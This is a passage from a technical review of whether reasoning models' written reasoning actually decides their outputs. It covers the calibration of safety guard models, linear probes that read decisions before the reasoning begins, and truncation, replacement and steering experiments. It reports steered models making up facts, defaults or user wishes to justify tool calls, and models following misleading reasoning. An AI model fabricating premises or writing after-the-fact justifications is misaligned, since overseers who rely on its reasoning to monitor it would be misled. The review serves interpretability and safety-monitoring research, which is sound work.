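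Overconfident scores might seem easy to fix, since there are standard methods for calibration, which means adjusting scores so that, for example, 70 percent of the messages with a score of 0.7 really are harmful. Many of these methods apply one increasing function $g$ to every score. But as Na points out, recall at a fixed false positive rate depends only on the order of the scores, and an increasing function leaves the order unchanged:

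$$s(x) > \tau \iff g(s(x)) > g(\tau)$$

Suppose a harmless message scores 0.995 and a harmful one scores 0.990. Rescaling might turn these into 0.80 and 0.75, which look more reasonable, but any threshold that catches the harmful message still flags the harmless one. Improving recall without adding false alarms requires a score that ranks the harmful message above the harmless one.

### Stated confidence, certainty prompts and averaging

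One possible new score is the model's stated confidence. Chegini and colleagues asked QwQ-32B for a confidence from 0 to 100 with each safety label, and compared this number with the label probability under the same prompt. With reasoning off, recall at a 1 percent false alarm rate was 10.0 percent for stated confidence and 30.6 percent for label probability. With reasoning on, it was 15.5 percent for stated confidence and 16.8 percent for label probability.

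Stated confidence had a recall of zero on five of the nine test sets with reasoning off and on four with reasoning on. It usually ranked messages much as the label probability did, but its values were too coarse. If 300 harmless messages all get a 95, no threshold can let through exactly 99 of them. Reasoning seems to improve stated confidence, and with reasoning on, it did much better than the label probability on OpenAI's moderation test set (29.0 against 6.7 percent).

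Another approach is to tell the model to answer "unsafe" only if it is at least, say, 90 percent certain. With reasoning on, this instruction raised recall on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, from 21.5 to 40.1 percent for QwQ-32B and from 35.9 to 55.0 percent for K2-Think. It changed direct answers less, but they were still generally better than reasoned ones at the 1 percent threshold.

The most promising remedy Chegini and colleagues tested is to average the scores from the two modes. A harmless message that scores 0.09 without reasoning and 0.99 with it averages 0.54. A harmful message that scores 0.60 and 0.99 averages about 0.80, so the average separates two messages that had the same score with reasoning. On CovidQA, averaging raised QwQ-32B's recall to 79.2 percent, higher than in either mode alone.

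Averaging helps less on safety detection. Compared with direct answers, it raised recall for three of the five general-purpose models, by at most 1.3 points, and lowered it for the other two, by up to 3.1 points. Its accuracy was the best of the three options or within about a point of the best. Averaging therefore recovers most of the recall lost to reasoning and keeps most of the accuracy, but the forum still has to run the reasoning. If the forum cares only about recall at 1 percent, direct answers alone are nearly as good and take much less computation.

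### Averaging over several reasoning texts

If the trouble comes from relying on one text, a natural fix is to sample $K$ texts and average the scores:

$$\bar{s}(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(\text{unsafe}\mid x, r_k)$$

This estimates the full average over texts. With enough samples, the cheating post would get about 0.72 and a blatant violation would get close to 1, so the order can change.

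The closest evidence comes from Welch and colleagues, who sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that agreed with the majority as the confidence score. When the model is nearly certain of its answer after each text, this share nearly equals an average of probabilities. The table gives ranking scores for one model, Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Task | One direct answer, probability | One reasoned answer, probability | Ten direct answers, agreement | Ten reasoned answers, agreement |
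|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Questions needing outside knowledge | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| University-level exam questions | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| Math with images | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.68 |

Agreement among reasoned answers worked well on math and recovered most of the loss on questions that need knowledge. But on pet breeds, the only plain classification task, it was far worse than the probability of a single direct answer. Recognizing obviously harmful content is probably more like naming a pet breed, while applying a policy with several exceptions may be closer to the other tasks. The measure also covers all thresholds and concerns whether answers are right or wrong, so we can't infer recall at a 1 percent false alarm rate from it.

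A strict limit creates a further problem for voting, because ten votes allow only eleven different scores. If more than 1 percent of harmless messages get ten votes out of ten for "unsafe", the only way to meet the limit is to flag nothing. Averaging probabilities would break the ties, but mostly through tiny differences between scores close to 1.

Guard models may make many such unanimous mistakes. When Na sampled new reasoning texts and took a majority vote, the verdict changed on only 5.08 percent of inputs. Averaging could still help, because a 6-to-4 majority and a 10-to-0 majority give the same verdict but different averages. Testing this would require measuring a guard's recall at a 1 percent false-alarm rate with one text and with ten.

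Sampling ten texts also uses about ten times as many reasoning tokens, even if they are generated in parallel. Averaging the two modes adds only one direct pass to a single reasoned answer, so I expect it to make better use of compute on simple moderation tasks. A system that reasons only when the direct score is uncertain could use even less.

### Why Apple found an accuracy gain and Na did not

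Chegini and colleagues at Apple found that reasoning raised their fine-tuned guard's accuracy by 3.6 points, while Na, who used the same training data, found no gain. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because they come from different comparisons. The Apple paper's appendix describes training Llama 3 8B on examples that all include reasoning text, and mentions no separate model trained on labels alone. So Chegini and colleagues turned reasoning on and off in a single model, while Na compared two separately trained copies.

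Training on reasoning text seems to have made the Apple guard less accurate at answering directly. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B scored 80.0 percent without reasoning. Afterwards, it scored 76.9 percent without reasoning and 80.6 percent with it. Much of the apparent 3.7-point gain from reasoning is therefore due to the drop in direct accuracy, since the fine-tuned guard with reasoning scored only 0.6 points higher than the original model without it.

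Some of that drop is probably due to a badly placed threshold. On OpenAI's moderation test set, the guard's accuracy was 66.6 percent without reasoning and 81.4 percent with it, but its AUROC was higher without reasoning (0.950 against 0.921). The scores without reasoning separated harmful from harmless content better, but the default threshold of 0.5 divided them poorly. Average AUROC over all nine test sets was also higher without reasoning (0.884 against 0.855).

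Apple's model is also more than six times the size of Na's and was trained on its data three times instead of once, and Na reports F1 instead of accuracy. A larger model might benefit from reasoning in ways a smaller one doesn't, but Apple's accuracy result can't show this without a comparison to the same model trained only on labels.

More surprisingly, at a false positive rate of 1 percent, the same fine-tuning raised the model's recall without reasoning from 31.8 to 40.0 percent but lowered its recall with reasoning from 29.5 to 13.8 percent. Training on examples with reasoning text may have given the weights useful knowledge that the model applied best when it wrote no reasoning, but labels alone might have taught it just as much. Training a second copy of the 8-billion-parameter model on labels alone, for the same three passes, would test this and also show whether Na's accuracy result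 holds for a larger model.

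## Reading the label from internal activations before the reasoning

Turning reasoning on and off shows how often it changes a label, but not when the label is determined. To study the timing, researchers train probes to predict the label from the model's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. If a probe can predict the label before the reasoning starts, they infer that the reasoning probably didn't determine it. This is the main evidence for the claim that labels are determined in advance, but it is weaker than the probes' high scores make it seem.

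### How a linear probe works

Suppose the forum wants to know whether its model has already chosen between "remove" and "keep" before it reasons. For each of 1,000 posts, the forum runs the model on the policy and the post, stopping at the last token before the reasoning. At that token it saves the activations of one layer, a list $h$ of perhaps 4,000 numbers. Then it lets the model reason and answer, and records the model's label, whether or not it is correct.

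The probe is a weighted sum of the saved numbers, which a standard function turns into a probability:

$$\hat{p}(\text{remove}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b) \qquad\qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training fits the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to the recorded labels and leaves the language model unchanged. Cox and colleagues used a simpler version, in which $w$ is the average activation for one answer minus the average for the other.

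With 4,000 numbers per post and only 1,000 posts, some choice of $w$ will almost always fit the labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. The probe's score is therefore informative only on posts it was not trained on. In five-fold cross-validation, researchers split the posts into five groups, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on every group.

They also need a text-only control, a similar classifier trained on words instead of activations. If it predicts the model's labels as well as the probe does, the probe may be detecting only the wording of the posts.

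### Refusing or complying

Ri and colleagues gave four open models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, 2,500 harmful prompts and 6,750 benign ones. Four guard models voted on whether each final response was a refusal. The probe used the last layer's activations at the first token of the reasoning. Its AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95 comes from scoring harmful and benign prompts separately. The table shows the results for all prompts together, next to a control that used only the first word of the reasoning.

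| Model | Probe | First word only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.971 | 0.499 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 0.949 | 0.500 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.897 | 0.515 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.939 | 0.601 |

The separate scores are more informative than the pooled ones because, when all the prompts are harmful, a probe can't predict refusals just by detecting harm.

However, the control is weak. For Olmo it scored exactly 0.500 with no variation, as it would if every reasoning text began with the same word. It shows that the first word doesn't reveal the decision, but the prompt still might. If a model refuses prompts that use a familiar trick and complies with the rest, a classifier that reads only the prompt could also predict the refusals.

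In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that wording can explain much of the accuracy of probes on a related task, telling malicious prompts from harmless ones. Their probes were more than 98 percent accurate on prompts like those in training, but a simple classifier that counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95 percent. When the researchers replaced the harmful content but kept the sentence structure, for example changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread", the probes still flagged most of the prompts as malicious.

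Wang and colleagues drew their malicious and harmless prompts from different collections, so wording is an unusually good clue to which prompts are malicious. Ri and colleagues' separate scores are harder to explain this way. GPT-OSS-20B refused about 77 percent of the harmful prompts from one collection and 55 percent from the other, so predicting refusal from the collection alone would give an AUROC of only about 0.59. Other features of the wording could raise that figure, and a classifier trained on the full prompts would show by how much.

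Ri and colleagues also trained probes at 20 positions along the prompt. The probes predicted the decision poorly for most of the prompt and much better near its end. This fits their view that the decision forms just before the reasoning starts. But an activation in these models can depend only on the tokens up to its position, so any property of the whole prompt, including its difficulty or its resemblance to a known attack, would also become readable late in the prompt.

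### Calling a tool and giving an unsafe answer

Esakkiraja and colleagues used a model's internal activations to predict whether it would call a software tool, such as a weather service. They tested Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two benchmarks. Predictions made before the first reasoning token had an AUROC above 0.90 for all four pairs of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 for three of them.

The benchmarks contain cues that could help the probe. In one, the list of available tools may be empty, which nearly determines the decision. The other combines requests that match the tools with requests that don't, so a probe that detects a mismatch can predict most decisions. A model that reasoned carefully about every request would use the same cues and reach the same decisions.

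The early probe agreed with a probe at the end of the reasoning more than 80 percent of the time. The later probe matched the model's decisions almost perfectly, so the early one mispredicted them in up to a fifth of cases.

In between, about 5 percent of the way into the reasoning, the AUROC dipped and then recovered. Ri and colleagues saw a similar dip in the separation between refusals and compliances. The models may have been reconsidering their initial answer, or the activations at a given token may mostly reflect the word the model is writing there. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for the second explanation. Linear probes trained to predict answers to exam questions from single tokens performed near chance throughout the reasoning, while probes that combined the activations of all tokens so far worked well.

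An earlier study offers less support for an early decision. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) used a probe to predict whether a model's response to a harmful request would be safe. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the probe's F1 was about 50 before any reasoning and rose steadily to between 75 and 80 by the end. Random guessing scored about 27 in their main test. They concluded that reliable prediction requires around half of the reasoning.

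Their text controls were also stronger, because the classifiers read the request and all of the reasoning. On one benchmark, with short reasoning, the probe reached an F1 of 69, compared with 52 for GPT-4.1-nano and 44 for a fine-tuned encoder. The outcome was therefore easier for a simple classifier to predict from the activations than for these models to predict from the text.

Chan and colleagues also found that probes trained at the end of the reasoning worked well on earlier activations, even better than probes trained for those points. They suggest that the model's stance is largely fixed early. A property of the request that stays the same throughout, such as how harmful it looks, would produce the same result. They acknowledge that the link could be only a correlation.

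### The flat line in Na's guard model

Na also fitted a probe at the end of the reasoning and applied it earlier, this time in a guard model. The probe's average confidence that the content was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start of the reasoning and at the token where the guard gives its verdict. Na concludes that the verdict is fixed before the reasoning is written.

A flat average can hide large changes. If one post's score goes from 0.95 to 0.39 and another's from 0.39 to 0.95, the average stays at 0.67 while both verdicts flip. A probe that had learned nothing would also give a flat line, because at every position it would predict the share of harmful examples in its training data. The first reading comes from an early token of the reasoning, so it can't show which label the guard's activations encoded before it began to write.

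A better test would be to train a new probe at each position and report how often it predicts the final verdict for individual posts. A probe fitted to late activations can fail on early ones only because the model encodes the verdict differently there, so even a rising line would be hard to interpret.

Na's other figure comes from a different model, LeanGuard, the encoder trained only on labels. Projecting its activations onto a single line separates harmful from harmless content with an AUROC of 0.926. Na takes this as a sign that the decision has no sequence of steps for reasoning to exploit. But LeanGuard's labels come from a linear layer on top of those activations, so training pushed the activations to be linearly separable. The figure supports the claim that one pass can do most of this task, but it isn't evidence of when the reasoning guard reaches its verdict.

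### How much an AUROC of 0.9 leaves open

An AUROC of 0.9 sounds as if the probe knows nearly every decision. Suppose, though, that a share $q$ of the forum's posts are hard, equally common among those the model removes and those it keeps, and that the model decides them only while reasoning. It settles all the other posts at once. The probe ranks the settled posts perfectly and gives every hard post the same middling score. The only pairs it can't rank are those in which both posts are hard, and it gets credit for half of these, so

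$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \frac{q^2}{2}$$

The AUROC is 0.98 if 20 percent of the posts are hard, and 0.90 if 45 percent are. The probe could therefore look excellent even if reasoning decided almost half of the labels.

Ri and colleagues report a lower balanced accuracy, 76 to 88 percent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of refusals and the share of compliances that a probe predicts correctly. In this simplified model, it would be $1 - q/2$, so the share of open decisions, $q$, would be between 24 and 47 percent.

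The calculation shows only that a high AUROC is compatible with many cases being undecided before the reasoning. It doesn't estimate how often reasoning matters, because a probe can miss a settled decision that the activations encode in a way no weighted sum can recover. Ri and colleagues grant that an early readable label is not a failure in itself, since some prompts are clear enough to need no deliberation.

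Results by task suggest that easy cases account for much of the high scores. The table averages Cox and colleagues' results for five small models on four yes-or-no tasks.

| Task | Probe's AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this social behavior acceptable? | 0.996 | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| Does this statement contain an anachronism? | 0.996 | 78.4% | 79.6% |
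| Is this sports statement plausible? | 0.910 | 72.2% | 81.5% |
| Does this conclusion follow? | 0.748 | 68.6% | 78.2% |

The probe predicts the final answer best on tasks where reasoning helps least, except on the sports questions. Reasoning helps on those about as much as on logic, even though the probe predicts the final answer fairly well before the reasoning starts. With Gemma 2 9B, the probe's AUROC was 0.956, yet replacing the reasoning with dots changed 52 percent of a sample of correct answers. The activations seem to have contained much of what determined the answer, but the model often failed to reach that answer without the written reasoning.

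Boppana and colleagues found a similar split in much larger models. In DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, a probe could predict many answers on MMLU, a broad exam, from the start of the reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose gradually. They also compared how fast the probe's accuracy grew with how fast another language model could detect an answer stated in the text. The average difference between these rates was 0.417 on MMLU but only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, so on the harder questions the answer emerged in the activations and the text at nearly the same rate. The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS-120B, with differences of 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

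Even on MMLU, the probe was at least 90 percent confident throughout in only 215 of 522 responses. In one of the others, the model had to work out what a `print` statement would output in Python 3. The probe first predicted the Python 2 answer, and its confidence rose to 90 percent as the model went through the options. Then the model considered how the versions differ, and both its text and the probe's prediction changed. An early reading would have correctly identified the answer the model initially favored, but not its final answer.

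### What the prompt and the weights supply

The activations just before the reasoning depend only on the prompt and the weights, so a probe there can at best recover $p_{\text{reasoned}}(y \mid x)$, the label's probability averaged over possible reasoning texts. For the post about the harbor map, that average was 0.72 for "remove". A probe may well recover this value, but nearly every "remove" could still depend on the model first writing that the "unless" clause applies.

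So a decision can be predictable before the model has finished making it. Still, because a weighted sum of activations can't compute much by itself, when it predicts the label, one pass through the weights must already have sorted the inputs by something closely related to the decision.

Being able to read the label before the reasoning begins is good evidence that, for clear refusals, judgments of social behavior and questions that mainly test recall, the weights and the prompt already supply most of the relevant information. It also fits the idea that larger models have more of the knowledge they need in their weights. On MMLU, a probe could read the largest DeepSeek-R1 model's answers early, but it started near chance on the 1.5-billion-parameter version.

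### Information that a model has but doesn't use

A probe shows that information is decodable, meaning that an outside classifier can extract it from the activations. The model uses that information only if changing it would change the output. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives two reasons why information can be decodable without being used. The probe may have learned a feature that merely accompanies the one of interest, and later layers may not depend on the information the probe extracts.

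*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's final layer often encoded the correct answer even when the model gave a wrong one. On trials where the model had just answered incorrectly, a probe on that layer recovered the right answer 74 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent for guessing.

A probe may also fail to read the label before the reasoning even though the model has already settled on it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations for the objects changed the answer, even though probes could read little about the count from them. In the last layer, probes could easily read the count from these activations, but replacing them no longer affected the answer.

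In the forum example, suppose the activations contain a feature for "gives enough detail to copy". The feature might push the model toward "remove" directly, with no effect from the written reasoning. Or it might lead the model to write that the post names the spot and the controller trick, and the model might need that sentence to reach the label. The probe's score would be the same in both cases.

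### Designs that would separate the explanations

The simplest improvement is a text control that uses the whole prompt. It should include a strong classifier as well as a word counter, and use the same training and test groups as the probe. If the probe still does better, wording alone is unlikely to explain its accuracy.

Matched pairs are a stricter test. The forum could write two posts that differ only in whether they say "unplug the controller for a second" or "do something with the controller". The first should be removed, while the second may stay. A probe that reads only the topic, the tone or the likeness to known cheating posts gives both the same score, so its accuracy can't exceed 50% on pairs that the model labels differently.

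*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) proves a bound of this kind and applies it to a related question, whether a model internally represents the paths it doesn't choose. In an earlier version of the experiment, a probe could identify the model's choice and get the right answer by elimination. Matched pairs prevented this, and the probe's accuracy was then 52.1 percent, not clearly better than chance. As Sion points out, the probe's failure to find the information doesn't show that it is absent.

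The most revealing prompts are those where the label the model gives directly differs from the one it gives after reasoning. In Ri and colleagues' tests, the two differed on up to 30 percent of prompts. If a probe at the start of the reasoning predicts the reasoned label on those prompts, the final decision was already implicit in the activations. If it predicts the direct label, it has detected an initial judgment that the reasoning changed. A single AUROC over all prompts mixes these cases with the many where the labels agree, so the probe's accuracy on prompts where the labels differ should be reported separately.

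Researchers have to intervene on the model to find out whether it uses the information a probe reads. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes amnesic probing, an established method that removes the information a probe relies on and measures whether the model's behavior changes. Earlier work with this method found that how well a probe reads a property need not correlate with how much the model's task depends on that property.

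## Cutting, replacing and steering the reasoning

Researchers can test what a label depends on by changing the reasoning text or the activations and checking whether the label changes. For the post about the harbor map, they could stop the model's reasoning after the second sentence, delete the sentence about the controller trick, or push the activations toward "keep".

A model can also follow reasoning that it doesn't need. Someone who can add 17 and 25 in their head may still copy a wrong total from a worksheet. If removing the reasoning leaves the label unchanged, the model didn't need it for that input, but replacing it with different text might still have changed the label.

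### Stopping the model early

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) stopped models after every sentence of their reasoning and made them answer by closing the reasoning section and writing the opening of the answer. They recorded what the model chose each time. The table shows how often all of a model's answers matched the one it gave with no reasoning.

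| Task | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B (high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a software tool | 97.7% | 99.0% | 87.3% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 58.6% | 67.9% | 56.1% |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 60.1% | 74.7% |
| Math with numeric answers | 19.4% | 31.2% | 9.9% |

Datta and colleagues emphasize that Qwen3-4B changed its answer on an average of only 32 percent of queries. When it did, it wrote about 760 more tokens after the last change. But this average combines tool choices, which almost never changed, with math answers, which usually did, so a different mix of tasks would have produced a very different figure.

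Some unchanged answers are also lucky guesses. Suppose a model settles a share $s$ of the questions before it reasons, guesses at random among $k$ options on the rest, and changes its answer only if the guess was wrong. The share of unchanged answers is then

$$u = s + \frac{1-s}{k}$$

With four options, the 58.6 percent for multiple-choice questions would mean that about 45 percent of Qwen3-4B's answers were fixed before it reasoned, after allowing for chance matches. With two labels, the same figure would mean only 17 percent. If the forum ran this test on "remove" and "keep", more than half the labels could stay the same even though reasoning had determined most of them. Chance can't explain the 97.7 percent for tools, however.

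### Where the answer forms

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used similar cuts to find the sentence at which a model settles on its answer. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model on math, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. After each sentence $i$ they recorded $p_i$, the model's confidence in whatever answer it would give at that point. The "commitment boundary" is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence:

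$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

Every text has a largest rise, so this definition guarantees a boundary even if confidence grows gradually. Scalena and colleagues found that the rise is usually abrupt. In GPT-OSS-20B's math reasoning, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Before the boundary, the model was sometimes confident in an answer it later gave up. Its confidence in the final answer stayed high after the boundary, even while it wrote that it should check its work.

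The boundary's position depended mostly on the model. Gemma often reached it after 13 to 23 percent of its reasoning tokens, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43 to 68 percent.

To test whether the earlier text mattered, the researchers changed some numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's solutions to competition math problems, moving each up or down by at most five. When they changed a fifth of the numbers before the boundary, the model kept its original answer in 61 percent of runs, compared with 95 percent when they changed a fifth of the numbers after it.

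That gap is probably somewhat too large. When the researchers corrupted the later text, they left the earlier text intact, but when they corrupted the earlier text, they removed everything after it, so the model had no chance to detect the error. The later text also has some effect on the answer. When the researchers changed half of its numbers, the model switched answers in 28 percent of runs.

Scalena and colleagues left out every text where the model could answer correctly without reasoning, or where reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5. Their results therefore describe what happens when reasoning matters, but not how often it does. These criteria would probably have excluded most of the tool choices in Datta and colleagues' tests.

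### Refusals after a fifth of the reasoning

Ri and colleagues ran truncation tests on decisions to refuse or comply, and concluded that the outcome rarely changes after the first 20 percent of the reasoning. For each prompt, they had the model write eight reasoning texts, cut each one at several points, and sampled eight final responses from each cut. If a share $q$ of those eight responses are refusals, the disagreement among them is

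$$4q(1-q)$$

This measure is 0 when all eight agree and 1 when they split evenly. It already averaged below 0.2 when only the first fifth of the reasoning remained, compared with 0.875 for coin tosses.

Responses that share an opening mostly agree, but the opening itself may have decided the outcome. Suppose five of the eight texts for a prompt begin by noting a legitimate use and always lead to compliance, while the other three begin by noting a danger and always lead to refusal. Disagreement among responses that share an opening would be zero at the 20 percent cut, even though the first few sentences had determined whether the model complied or refused.

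Ri and colleagues partly address this by comparing responses with reasoning on and off. They sampled 32 responses to each prompt in each mode and compared the majority outcomes. Depending on the model and the type of prompt, the majority outcome was the same in both modes for 70 to 97 percent of prompts, so for most prompts neither the opening nor the rest of the reasoning changed what the model usually did. With reasoning on, three of the four models tended to comply more often, and GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more often.

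The researchers also looked for places where the reasoning switches sides, for example from arguments for refusing to arguments for complying. They found at least one switch in 15 to 34 percent of the texts. They sampled 100 responses from just before and just after each switch, and found no significant effect for 71 to 92 percent of the switches. About three quarters of all switches came when at least 95 percent of the responses already agreed. The switches that had an effect nearly always pushed the outcome in the direction the text argued for. By their counts, such a switch occurred about once in every 5 to 11 reasoning texts.

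Text inserted from outside the model can have a much larger effect. SafePath, an existing defense, inserts a short safety reminder at the start of the reasoning. The reminder reduced Olmo-3-7B-Think's compliance with harmful prompts from 70.6 to 30.7 percent, but raised its refusal of harmless ones from 21.2 to 49.1 percent. A probe could predict most of this model's decisions from the first token of its reasoning because the model usually goes on to write reasoning that fits them, but different reasoning could still change many of them. The reminder had little effect on GPT-OSS-20B, changing each rate by about 4 points.

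### Replacing the reasoning

Cox and colleagues tested separately whether a model needs its reasoning and whether it follows that reasoning. For each model and task, they took 50 questions the model had answered correctly and replaced the reasoning either with dots or with a lightly edited version that implied the opposite answer without stating it. The table shows how often the answer changed, averaged over their five small models.

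| Task | Replaced with dots | Replaced with misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Is this social behavior acceptable? | 1% | 18% |
| Does this conclusion follow? | 6% | 32% |
| Does this statement contain an anachronism? | 7% | 68% |
| Is this sports statement plausible? | 24% | 36% |

The models seldom needed their written reasoning to spot an anachronism, yet they followed misleading reasoning about two thirds of the time. "After the fact" accurately describes the reasoning they normally write, but bad reasoning could still make their answers worse. Judgments of social behavior depended least on the written reasoning in both tests.

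The figures for dots probably understate how much the models' answers depend on their reasoning. A model that guesses between two labels will repeat its old answer half the time, so the share of answers that depended on the reasoning may be about twice as large. The sample also includes only correct answers, so it doesn't measure how often the reasoning led a model to a wrong answer.

### Deleting one sentence at a time

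In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) deleted single sentences from the reasoning of 16 models, including several commercial ones, and counted how often the answer changed. Their tasks included labeling film reviews by sentiment and news stories by topic, and solving grade-school math problems.

| Model | Deletions that changed the answer, sentiment | Deletions that changed the answer, math |
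|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 4.8% |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 6.4% | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 35.6% | 92.5% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 87.5% |

Single sentences in the written reasoning affected Nemotron-Ultra's and DeepSeek-R1's answers far more in math than in sentiment classification. On news topics, deletions changed DeepSeek-R1's label 83 to 84 percent of the time, so a task with a few fixed labels can also depend on the written reasoning. The general-purpose models rarely changed their answers on sentiment or math.

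A low score doesn't prove that a model ignores its reasoning. If four sentences each say that a review is negative, the model still has three of them after one is deleted. GPT-5.4 gave its original sentiment label 98.2 percent of the time when it saw only one sentence of its reasoning, so its reasoning on that task was highly redundant. Basu and Chakraborty recognize that reasoning can help even when no single sentence is essential, which they call "scaffolding". Their main example is Kimi-K2.5 on math, where deletions changed only 1 percent of answers, although accuracy was 94 points higher with reasoning than without.

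Some of Basu and Chakraborty's other numbers are hard to believe. Kimi-K2.5 scored 3 percent on sentiment when it answered directly, but a model that guessed between "positive" and "negative" would score about 50. When o4-mini saw a single sentence of its reasoning, it gave its original sentiment label only 1.6 percent of the time. Most likely, many of these responses contained no readable label and were counted as wrong or changed. Basu and Chakraborty tried three prompts to rule out a formatting problem, but Kimi-K2.5 scored 0 percent with all of them, which makes such a problem seem more likely. If many labels were unreadable, o4-mini's 88.3 percent is weak evidence of how it labels film reviews, and the 94-point gain for Kimi-K2.5 is also doubtful.

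The same researchers ran a more useful test with artificial reviews. When a review contained a single clue to its sentiment, deletions changed the labels given by DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Opus and GPT-OSS-120B 3 to 18 percent of the time. When the clues conflicted, as in a review that praises the story but criticizes the acting, the labels changed 28 to 35 percent of the time. The figures are rough because each task had only 100 examples, but the increase appears in all three models. The forum's post also contains conflicting clues, because it is a sincere complaint that gives enough detail to copy a cheat.

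### What a stable verdict can show

If a model settles on a label before it reasons, it should give the same label whatever reasoning it then writes. When Na resampled the reasoning of a reasoning guard, the majority verdict changed on only 5.08 percent of inputs. Na concludes that the reasoning justifies a first verdict and rarely corrects it.

Low variation in verdicts across reasoning texts is compatible both with reasoning that does nothing and with reasoning that works every time. If ten accountants add up the same column of figures on paper, they should all get the same total, even though each of them needed the paper to work it out.

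Na's argument depends on a different quantity. Let $\hat{y}_0$ be the verdict the guard would give directly and $\hat{y}$ the verdict it gives after reasoning. Na assumes that the two agree on nearly all inputs:

$$\Pr[\hat{y} = \hat{y}_0] \geq 1 - \epsilon$$

If so, reasoning can correct at most a share $\epsilon$ of the verdicts. Resampling, however, only compares reasoned verdicts with each other and never measures $\hat{y}_0$. Suppose a guard gets 20 percent of inputs wrong when it answers directly, and its reasoning fixes every mistake. New reasoning would then lead to the same correct verdicts, so the test would show no changes, although $\epsilon$ is 20 percent.

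The 5.08 percent figure does show that the guard's verdicts depend little on which of its usual reasoning texts it writes. Na could estimate $\epsilon$ by making the same guard answer with its reasoning left empty and counting how many verdicts differ. A guard trained to reason may answer poorly without reasoning, as the Apple guard did, so some of the differences would reflect the unfamiliar format.

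### Pushing the activations

Steering changes the activations instead of the text. Esakkiraja and colleagues averaged a model's activations just before the reasoning, once over requests where it went on to call a tool and once over requests where it didn't. The difference between these averages is a direction $v$. They then added a multiple of it to the activations at one layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

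A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model toward calling a tool, and a negative one pushes it away. Esakkiraja and colleagues report that this steering flipped between 7 and 79 percent of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. At the strongest settings with reasoning on, the range was 11 to 79 percent. Steering with a direction of similar strength from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions, so the effect is specific to the decision about tools.

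In one example, a user asks the model to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Normally the model replies that it can't play music. After steering, it still writes in its reasoning that it can't, but then writes that the user must want the volume set, and calls the tool with the volume at 100. Such inventions were common. Two other language models classified how the reasoning changed, and on one benchmark they agreed on how to classify 58 cases where steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of these, Qwen3-4B had made up facts, default values or wishes of the user to justify the call.

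These results show that the direction influences the decision, but not that the written reasoning has no effect. Steering might change the decision directly, with the reasoning made up to match, or it might change the reasoning, which then leads the model to a different decision. In another example, steering made the model question whether "Pleasanton" was a complete enough location and ask for more information instead of searching for a hair salon, so a bad argument seems to have changed the outcome.

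One comparison favors the second explanation. At the strongest setting, steering flipped more of Qwen3-4B's decisions with reasoning on than with it off.

| Benchmark and direction of the push | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| When2Call, away from a tool | 49% | 18% |
| When2Call, toward a tool | 62% | 29% |
| BFCL, away from a tool | 26% | 20% |
| BFCL, toward a tool | 53% | 27% |

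The model may be easier to steer when it reasons because the reasoning influences its decision. It may also be because the researchers applied the push at every token, so a model that wrote hundreds of tokens of reasoning received it many more times. Copying the steered reasoning into an unsteered model would distinguish between these explanations. If that model also set the volume to 100, this would show that the text alone is enough to change the decision.

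### Invented premises

Cox and colleagues steered their five small models on the same four yes-or-no tasks. Steering toward the opposite answer changed more answers than steering equally strongly in a random direction. In one case, a model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported its new answer to a question about sports. In another, a model correctly wrote that limes are the cheapest fruit on a stand and then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

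Cox and colleagues argue that the push can't be working through the text in cases like the limes, where the text supports the opposite answer. This is good evidence that the activations can override the reasoning. However, the push continued while the model wrote its answer, so the push may only have favored one answer at the last moment. They acknowledge this and suggest stopping the push before the answer begins.

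Much of the steered reasoning had also broken down. Cox and colleagues used GPT-5-mini as a judge to classify a random sample of 200 steered texts twice, to check its consistency. In the first round, 47 texts had false premises that supported the conclusion, 40 had true premises that didn't support it, and 108 had false premises that didn't support it. The other five were classified as sound. Breakdowns became more common as the steering got stronger, so the strongest settings are a poor guide to how the models normally reason.

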